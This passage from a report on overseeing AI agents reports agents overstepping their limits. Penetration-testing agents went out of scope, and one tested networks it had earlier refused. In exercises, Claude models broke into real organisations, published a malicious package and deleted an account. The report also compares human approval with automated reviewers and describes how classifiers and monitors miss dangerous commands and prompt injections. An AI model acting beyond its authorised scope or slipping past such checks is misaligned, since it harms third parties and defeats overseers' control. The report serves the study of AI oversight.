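| Conditions | Still no visitors; before 05:00 |
| Proof of completion | The server's start time is later than 02:10 and its home page loads |
| State | Pending |

The software writes this record before anything happens. When the agent requests the restart, the program that holds the key compares the request with the record. It refuses a request for 203.0.113.15, however similar the job. It then counts the visitors again. If there are any, it refuses the restart and the operator gets a new request.

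If everything matches, the program marks the approval as used and restarts the server. It changes the state to "complete" only after it has read the new start time and loaded the home page. If the program crashes halfway through, the record is still pending when it runs again. It can then check the start time first, so it neither skips the restart nor repeats it. If the operator had rejected the restart, the record would list it as forbidden, and an unchanged start time would be evidence that the rejection had taken effect.

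A visitor could still arrive in the short time between the count and the restart. Santos-Grueiro's design avoids such gaps by making the check and the action a single indivisible step, which is possible in a database but hard to do with a server restart. The company could reduce the risk by first directing new visitors elsewhere. A record can't fix a bad decision, but it will show later what the operator knew.

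Santos-Grueiro tested the approach on coding agents, withdrawing their permission to publish after they had read it. When the publishing service checked only that the code and destination were as expected, agents based on three leading models published all twelve times. When the service also checked the permission as part of publishing, none did. In eleven of the twelve protected runs, the agent instead published to a test site it had separate permission to use, as its instructions allowed. In separate speed tests, the extra check added less than a millisecond on average.

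The evidence for Bindschaedler and colleagues' version is weaker. They reconstructed records from 271,035 past decisions and other traces in code review, translation and writing assistance, but did not compare their design with an approval system in use.

### Why a yes to an objective is harder to bind

A program can compare "restart 203.0.113.14" with a record character by character, but it can't do this with "install current security updates on eight servers", because the commands don't exist yet when the operator approves the task. If the agent later tries to stop a database so that an update can finish, a person or another language model has to judge whether this is part of installing updates. If a language model makes that judgment, what the approval covers depends on that model's interpretation.

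It is also harder to tell when the work is finished. A new start time shows that a restart happened, but a finding of "no outdated software" depends on which software the agent looked for. A free-text reply such as "yes, but leave the forum alone" also causes trouble if some of the forum work already has a stored approval, as the Agno tests showed.

A detailed confirmation can help if the software turns it into a separate permission for each action. Santos-Grueiro accepts a standing rule such as "always allow" only if the system derives permission for each exact action from a recorded scope. The software could turn "Restart each of these eight servers once" into eight records like the one above, but it couldn't do the same with "Clean up" because nobody has said which files to delete.

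OpenAI's toolkit has an "always approve" option that covers every later call to the same tool during the run. This saves time, but if one tool can restart any server, choosing the option when the agent asks to restart the forum's server also approves restarting the shop's.

### How far the results apply

The audit found faults in particular versions of fast-changing software: ADK 2.14.0, CrewAI 1.15.37 and Agno 3.1.12. The public workflows ran on n8n 2.43.5. Mastra, another toolkit, passed a small set of tests involving deletion, email and payments. Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026) date the tested CrewAI version to 7 November and list version 1.15.45 by 24 November. A release in between fixed a related problem, in which earlier results went missing when a run resumed after human feedback. None of the listed changes clearly fixes the lost approvals, so newer versions still need testing.

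It is hard to know how many working agents have these faults. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilots, and 17 had written their own scaffolding. In their wider survey, 61% of deployed systems used an existing framework. These figures are from 2025, and participants came partly from the researchers' professional networks. A team that writes its own scaffolding avoids CrewAI's bug but could easily make the same mistake. The audit didn't test any private code.

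The n8n sample has a similar problem. Deng and colleagues picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, and public workflows are often tutorials or demonstrations, so the 6.8% is a poor estimate for the workflows companies run privately. Approval steps may also be rare. Tang and colleagues detected one before an outside action in only 167 of 6,003 public AI workflows (2.8%).

None of the tests involved repairing servers. The model tests also included the full conversation history, but software often shortens it during a long job. An agent working through twelve servers overnight could forget an approval more often than these agents did.

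## A trial of command-by-command approval against an automated reviewer

Software that follows every approval and rejection can still do damage if people approve the wrong things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial that measured how often people do this. The company published it in August, when it announced that auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, would replace command-by-command approval as the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

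### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers had to answer permission prompts while working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation has a description ("Run the test suite"), the command and the question "Do you want to proceed?"

Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring, so they had no reason to watch for a planted command. Anthropic also had auto mode review the same commands.

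The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
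| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode for each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only six more commands than auto mode stopped alone, a gain of 0.6 percentage points, and all 1,053 people would have had to answer prompts throughout their sessions.

Testers were less useful where auto mode failed. They rejected only 5.2% of the dangerous commands it allowed (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some of the commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous, though Anthropic's article doesn't list them.

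Testers also did worse as their sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the gap between testers and auto mode. Even early on, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so regular breaks would not have closed the gap. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, testers who saw that prompt late may have differed in other ways, such as working faster.

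### Approval rates in everyday use

Outside the trial, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%.

Neither figure shows whether users are careless. If five in every thousand commands are harmful, users who reject 30 per thousand may have stopped all five or none. Anthropic could tell these possibilities apart in the trial because it knew which command was dangerous.

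The number of users who avoid the prompts is more worrying. According to Anthropic, 62% have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules to allow some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

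The prompts may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains.

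Researchers were studying this problem in security warnings long before AI agents existed. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a brain-imaging study that found a dramatic drop in visual processing after the second exposure to a warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded the warnings less and less. The decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. Permission prompts for agents are close to the worst case, since they all look alike and nearly all are harmless.

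Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of the same decline among people who review agents' code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, they studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents. Between the first and second half of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents were improving, approving more of their work and commenting less may have been reasonable.

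People seem to know that their attention slips. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners in which 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, and the true level of care may well be lower. However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a prompt about something plainly serious may still get their attention.

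### Why users send back so many plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans and don't just approve them out of habit. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what they wanted.

But the rejection rate doesn't measure what share of harmful plans users catch. Suppose users see 100 plans, five of which would cause damage, and reject 39. They may have caught all five, or they may have rejected 39 harmless plans and approved every damaging one. Calculating the share caught requires knowing which plans were harmful, and Anthropic's figures don't include that.

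Users also reject plans for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes an approval menu in which users choose "No, keep planning" to tell Claude what to change. Someone who picks it may have spotted a disastrous deletion or may just want a different file name. People can also read a flawed plan without noticing the problem, as most participants did in the experiment by He and colleagues. A version of Anthropic's trial that swapped in one harmful plan would be a much better test.

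### How auto mode decides

Most file work never reaches the automated reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's rules for allowing, denying or asking about actions. With a few exceptions, it then lets Claude read files and edit those in the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the reviewer, a separate language model that acts as a classifier.

The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the model looks at it again and reasons through the decision. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees. The quick check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, but the full process blocked 0.4%. The trial with 1,053 testers has no equivalent figure, because Anthropic reports only what happened to the dangerous commands.

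The classifier bases its decision on the user's messages and the actions Claude has requested. It doesn't normally receive Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't receive tool results either, which keeps hostile text in a web page from reaching it directly. A separate check scans those results for hidden instructions and warns Claude about them.

On a live network, this protection can also hide a command's risks from the classifier. Suppose that Claude counts the recent visitors to 203.0.113.14, supposedly a spare among the company's web servers, and finds that customers are making payments there. The classifier would see that Claude ran the count, but not the result. If Claude then asked to restart the server, the classifier would have to judge the request without the most important fact.

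Anthropic's list of actions that the classifier blocks by default includes deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk, granting access permissions and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. To let Claude overwrite a shared history of code changes, for example, the user has to say which branch, or line of development, it may overwrite. The permission normally covers that action once.

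The classifier should always refuse data exfiltration, which means sending code, passwords or other private data to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add other actions for the classifier to always refuse.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action they were asked about. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't happen and Claude carries on with its other work. If the classifier doesn't answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

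Users can also keep approval for particular commands, such as restarts, while auto mode handles the rest.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant production-level damage, such as deleting rows from a live database.

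Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, and six in each mode caused serious harm, the rates would be 6% and 2.4% even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

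Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a production database, where an agent can do more damage, may be more likely to keep manual approval on. The comparison is still useful because it comes from real work, but it's much weaker evidence than the trial, in which people and auto mode judged the same commands.

### Other tests of human reviewers

No outside group appears to have repeated the trial with the same design. Similar experiments have found very different catch rates.

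*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest study to a trial of command-by-command approval against an automated reviewer. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

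For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for people to review, including all seven that went too far. These people blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, so answering fewer prompts didn't make them noticeably better at catching them. This matters for auto mode, which also hands decisions back to a person when it gets stuck.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For 114 of the 140 rules, they chose to have the assistant ask each time. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about, and blocked only about 40% of such actions overall. Yan added people to this group later without random assignment, so the comparison is a little less reliable. People may also have wanted some of the actions they approved, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone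 allowed although they hadn't requested it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has built the report from raw invoice rows. "Send report.csv to the auditor" looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

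With an ordinary prompt, volunteers rejected 45% of the unsafe requests. Giving them the exact details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps raised this to 67.5%. When the prompt also combined these facts and stated the consequence, they rejected 75.8%, although the increase from 67.5% could be due to chance. Volunteers who saw the consequence also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7% for the ordinary prompt.

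| Setting | Harmful requests | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | One among many | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, person decides every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, person decides what a model passes on | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |

The large differences are probably due in part to how often reviewers saw harmful requests. A volunteer who finds something wrong with every second request will keep looking, but Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command among harmless ones. They also had to interrupt other work to review commands, while participants in the other two experiments only had to review. On a working network, harmful commands are rare and the operator usually has other work to do, so I expect the catch rate to be closer to Anthropic's figure.

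In another setting, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent deceived them.

### Commands that don't look dangerous

Auto mode's 89% also depends on the commands in the test. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous ones, but an agent that makes a mistake will often propose a command that looks reasonable.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In these misses, it usually identified the action as risky but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without meaning to let Claude overwrite the PR's history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 25%.

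Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as restarting services, cancelling jobs and deleting old files. These tasks are fairly close to the work on the company's web servers. Many of the requests were vague about which items the agent could touch. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions, or 54%. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approved 93%, and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

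Better judgment could not have prevented most of these errors, because in 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the tools' output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that colleagues' files were off limits. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved it.

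Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. The reviewers now approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions. They also wrongly blocked far fewer permitted actions. For Claude Code, the share fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the scope included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

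This is a good argument for the detailed confirmation of the web-server job, with its list of eight addresses and its forbidden actions. The operator writes the limits once, and both the agent and the automated reviewer can use them for the rest of the run. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because Yang and colleagues took their scope sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and a real operator will leave something out. The figures for Claude Code are also uncertain, since its reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

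Sometimes even a perfect description of a command's scope won't help, because the harm is in a program that the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a standard command for removing temporary files from a software project. A file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command can remove only temporary files in one folder and all the source code in another.

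The researchers built 102 tasks with this kind of hidden harm and ran Claude Code's auto mode on them, using models from other companies as the agent and the classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks. When they replaced the classifier with a reviewer that first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and looks at what changed, the rate fell to 6.9%.

That approach would suit updates to the company's web servers, because the agent could try each update on a copy first. But it can't undo anything that leaves the copy, such as an email or a payment, so Wu and colleagues kept the copy off the network. A trial run also wouldn't show how a restart affects live visitors.

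### Deliberate attacks and the remaining 11%

Anthropic also had two outside companies attack auto mode. In tests by Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. In tests by Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer switched on.

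The zero result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer itself works, because Anthropic's latest models already resisted almost all of the attacks. Only 0.09% succeeded against them even with permission checks bypassed. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, also objects in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. He agrees that people can't keep approving actions every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

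At the trial's rates, auto mode would allow 110 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, and people would allow 864. If the agent proposed dangerous commands at the same rate, an operator could hand over nearly eight times as much work in auto mode before the same number of dangerous commands got through. That is a large improvement, but Willison's objection still stands for any action that a company can't tolerate even once. A maintenance account without permission to delete customer data can't delete it, even if auto mode allows the command.

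### From paid testers to a company's own servers

The testers had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs. They also didn't know it well, whereas an administrator might recognise "archive-2019" as the folder that holds the invoices. Both differences suggest that people would do better on their own systems. But administrators have deadlines and other work, and the testers knew they were being evaluated. It's hard to say what the net effect would be, but the catch rate would have to rise more than sixfold to match auto mode's.

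The automated reviewer's job is probably harder in network operations than in coding. A dangerous coding command often looks dangerous, as when it deletes a whole folder or sends a password to a stranger. Restarting a server is routine, and whether it causes damage depends on who is using the server at that moment. The trial didn't test commands like that, but the results from Yang and colleagues give some reason to expect a lower catch rate.

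Anthropic was also assessing its own product, auto mode, when it wanted customers to switch to it. It decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and it wrote the classifier's list of things to block. If the commands came mostly from categories on that list, the test would have favoured auto mode. I don't think this explains all of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, because the gap is so large, but publishing the commands would let others check.

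In the announcement, Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves, rather than rely on auto mode, for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In its earlier article, Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems and acknowledges that someone who checks every action carefully might be worse off with it.

This advice is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6% unless the review differs greatly from the one in the trial. For the web servers, that could mean asking an administrator to approve twelve restarts instead of 360 commands, and showing who is using each server and what will stop working. The volunteers who saw consequences spelled out took a median of 33 seconds per decision, twice as long as with an ordinary prompt. At that speed, reviewing twelve restarts would take less than seven minutes, and reviewing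 360 commands would take more than three hours. Nobody has yet measured how many bad restarts an administrator would catch this way.

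## Agents watched continuously on a university network

An administrator can carefully review twelve restarts, but not the thousands of small commands that a search for security weaknesses may take. Live supervision may be more practical for that kind of work.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, continuously watched AI agents run a penetration test on a university network that people were using. A penetration test is an attack that a network's owner authorises to find weaknesses before criminals do. Lin and colleagues released the study in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

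### Ten professionals and a team of agents

The network belonged to a large university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, or blocks of neighbouring addresses. Seven subnets were open to the internet and five were reachable only through the university's private connection. Ten security professionals and several agents each looked for weaknesses, starting from an account with a student's permissions.

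The researchers built their own scaffolding, ARTEMIS, in which one model leads the work and starts sub-agents to investigate particular targets. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One configuration used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models to lead and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten, to match the time the professionals had.

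| | ARTEMIS, mixed models | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | Each professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 11 | 11 | 3 to 13 |
| Valid findings | 9 (82%) | 6 (55%) | 3 to 13 (75% to 100%) |
| Place out of 15 | 2nd | 7th | 1st to 13th |
| Cost per hour | $59 | $18 | About $60 |

The ranking rewarded serious and technically difficult findings. Each configuration ran only once, so luck could have moved either one a few places. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones they used. Some of the invalid findings came from misread replies. In one case, ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

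### Rules, watchers and off-switches

The university had authorised the testing through a published policy, which protects people who report weaknesses and prohibits destructive or very disruptive actions. The agents' instructions listed the permitted address ranges and told them not to touch anything else, publish university data or disrupt normal use. If an agent found an attack that could knock out a service, it was to record the weakness without trying the attack. Password guessing was acceptable "within reason".

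These limits resemble the detailed confirmation for the web servers, except that the researchers wrote them and no agent had to restate them. The professionals' instructions also required them to stop and ask for permission if an action seemed more likely to do harm than good, but the agents' instructions had no similar checkpoint.

During each agent's run, a member of the research team watched its actions in real time. The monitors were computer science students with experience in networking and security, and the university's IT department had trained them. They were to look for any contact with systems outside the listed subnets, including suppliers' machines, and for anything that could cause an outage, destroy data, lock people out of their accounts or deceive someone into helping.

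A monitor could kill the agent's process, shut down the machine it was running on, or cut that machine's network connection. It helps to have all three. A scan the agent has already started may continue after the agent's process ends, but it can't reach other machines once the connection is cut.

Meanwhile, IT staff watched the network's logs and equipment, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's account of its own work. If ARTEMIS falsely reported that it had logged in to a server, a student reading the report would have had to trust it or check, whereas the server's own records would show that the login had failed. The staff also approved some actions that the network's defences had flagged and would normally have blocked. This was a form of action approval, but its purpose was to let the test continue, and it meant that the agents faced weaker defences than a real intruder would.

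### No agent left its scope

Lin and colleagues saw no out-of-scope or unsafe activity from any agent or professional. The monitors therefore seem never to have needed their off-switches.

It's unclear whether supervision kept the agents in scope, because nobody ran the same agents unwatched for comparison. The instructions may have been enough. ARTEMIS also has its own safeguards. It writes detailed instructions for each sub-agent, partly to keep it in scope, and its checking module rejects findings about machines outside the scope. Or the models may have had plenty to do inside the 12 subnets.

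The study also couldn't measure the monitors' catch rate, because there were no harmful actions to catch. Planting a fake out-of-scope command in the log, much as Anthropic planted dangerous prompts in its trial, would have tested the monitors without risk to the network.

Also, only five agent runs got far enough to report any findings, not counting some shorter trials with hints. If agents like these strayed in a third of their runs, five clean runs in a row would still happen about one time in eight.

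*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. The researchers gave 40 people with penetration-testing experience eight hours each to attack an isolated network built for the study. Half worked with Claude Code running the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and half had no AI. The researchers also ran the same agent once on its own. Everyone had the same written scope.

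| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that went out of scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Out-of-scope attempts in a typical run (median) | 0 | 5.5 | 73 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs with a finding on an internal machine | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

Having a person present probably restrained the agent, since 16 of the 20 people who worked with it recorded fewer out-of-scope attempts than it made alone. But most of them still let it make some, and four recorded between 85 and 133. The agent ran alone only once, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

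Some participants caused the out-of-scope testing themselves. One participant's agent included an out-of-scope network in its suggestions, and the participant picked it. The agent later recognised that the network wasn't in the original scope but continued, treating the participant's choice as permission. Another agent refused to test networks outside its scope, then tested them later in the same run.

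These participants had to monitor the scope while trying to break into a network. Lin and colleagues' monitors had no other task, which is a good reason to expect them to monitor better. It's also a good reason to have separate people operate and watch where a company can afford both.

### Many small steps

Live supervision suits a penetration test because most of the test's steps do little harm individually. Lin and colleagues warn that a large scan can slow down important services much as a deliberate attempt to overload them would. A reviewer approving commands one at a time would see no reason to refuse any of them, but this damage builds up, so someone who sees a server struggling may have time to stop the scan.

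Approving each command would also take too long. Suppose an agent runs one command every 30 seconds. In 16 hours it would make 1,920 requests, and a person who took 20 seconds to answer each one would spend nearly 11 hours on them. If eight sub-agents worked at that pace, a request would arrive about every four seconds, faster than the person could answer.

ARTEMIS averaged 2.8 sub-agents at once but reached eight. Someone following one agent can ask why it is connecting to a particular machine, but with eight running, they can probably only skim for unfamiliar addresses and alarming words. Yu and colleagues similarly point out that one broad instruction can set off a series of actions against several targets, too many for a person to monitor.

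Sixteen hours is also two working days, so the watchers have to work in shifts, and whoever takes over needs to know what the agent has already broken into. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, even though they had to click something each time. A person watching a log doesn't have to do anything, so attention could fade even faster, though Lin and colleagues didn't measure this.

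Even an attentive watcher would be too slow to stop some attacks. SQL injection, which Lin and colleagues mention, is one example. It inserts database commands into an input such as a web form, and a single request can delete a whole table.

Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope in software, as a firewall could for the company's web servers. The monitor could then focus on spotting machines inside the scope that are starting to fail.

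### The price of a watcher

Lin and colleagues put the GPT-5 configuration at $18 an hour and a professional at about $60, based on average US pay. The first figure covers only the use of the models. Adding a watcher gives:

hourly cost per agent = cost of running the agent + watcher's hourly pay ÷ number of agents watched

If the watcher earns a professional's rate and watches one agent, the total is $18 + $60 = $78, which is more than it would cost to hire the professional to do the test. If the watcher watches two agents, the total falls to $18 + $30 = $48 per agent.

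| | GPT-5 configuration | Mixed-model configuration |
|---|---|---|
| No watcher | $18 | $59 |
| One watcher per agent | $78 | $119 |
| One watcher for two agents | $48 | $89 |
| One watcher for four agents | $33 | $74 |

The configuration that came second was the expensive one. Its hourly cost was almost as high as a professional's, even without supervision, so one watcher would need to cover more than 60 such agents to bring the hourly cost per agent, including supervision, below a professional's.

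Hourly cost alone doesn't give a full comparison, because the agents and professionals produced different numbers of valid findings. Over the ten scored hours, the GPT-5 configuration cost about $30 per valid finding without a watcher, and the mixed one about $66. With one watcher each, they cost $130 and $132 per finding, so saving money on a weaker model makes little difference once someone is paid to watch. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings, at roughly $87 per finding. These are rough figures from single runs, with trivial and serious findings counted equally.

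The estimate of $60 an hour for a watcher may be too high, since the university used students, but the calculation also leaves out the IT staff, the training and the time somebody spent rejecting the GPT-5 configuration's five bad reports. Over a full 16-hour run, a professional watcher would have cost $960, more than three times the $291 cost of running that configuration.

Sharing a watcher saves $30 an hour per agent but halves the attention each agent gets. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how much more a person misses when watching two logs, which none of these studies measured.

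### Helping the agent and keeping it safe

People also intervene in a run to help the agent succeed. This reason for having a person there is separate from safety, and evidence for it is easily mistaken for evidence about safety.

*AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent based on GPT-4o 33 deliberately vulnerable machines to break into. The agent succeeded on 21% of them alone and 64% with a person's help. On the 11 machines with publicly known flaws from real software, help raised the number of successes from one to eight.

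The person helped by dividing the job into smaller tasks, such as finding the target and then getting into it. After each task, the agent reported back, and the person chose the next one or pointed out a mistake. The software also cleared the agent's working notes between tasks, so the agent had less irrelevant text to process. Nobody checked whether a command might do damage, because the targets were disposable. The jump from 21% to 64% is therefore no evidence that human review makes an agent safer.

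Software soon took over much of this planning. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 120 vulnerable targets with as little human involvement as possible. PentestGPT, an older system that relied on a person to guide it and run its commands, made little progress beyond the first scan. Claude Code, working alone, often broke in, though it tended to abandon one line of attack for another. The researchers then added a conventional planning program that tracks what the agent has learned and which steps are possible next. With this program, 88% of attempts reached an interactive command line on the target.

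By December 2026, the strongest models could break into much harder targets without human help. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it on their own in every run they completed, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute, a UK government body, had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

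The user's skill also seems to matter less. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people with no security expertise can use Claude Code to solve hacking challenges that were out of reach with the chatbots of August 2025, and can do so in under an hour.

Human help is still useful with some models. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the agent alone produced more findings than the average person working with it, but it kept working on one vulnerable website and never got past the outer part of the network. One participant whose agent had stalled on the same site sent it to a different one, and from there it reached the internal machines. People who worked with the agent got much deeper into the network than it did alone, but three-quarters of them also went out of scope, so a person who helps an agent make progress can still fail to contain it.

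As models improve, a company loses one reason to pay someone to watch an agent and must justify the cost on safety alone. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Paying a professional to watch it throughout would have cost about $318.

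## Test runs in which Claude attacked real organisations

The monitors on the university network saw no agent leave its scope. But in 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models strayed from hacking exercises and broke into real organisations' systems. People set the objective each time, but nobody intervened once the runs had started.

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, after searching 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, added an incident from January that the search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe.

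### Four exercises that reached the internet

All four incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, had built the exercises around fictional companies. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

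There were seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

| Model | How it left the exercise | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, for the fictional company to install | 15 outside systems installed it, and Claude entered one security company's live database |
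| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for the fictional one, which had almost the same name | Several hundred rows of live data, including user records; at least one deleted account |
| An internal research model | Looked for its target elsewhere after the target machine shut down | One company's system, from which it downloaded files |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Looked elsewhere after accidentally making its own target unreachable | An outside organisation's machine and one person's private information |

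PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, so the damage was probably less than one would expect from 15 systems. When Anthropic sent its first warnings in July, neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

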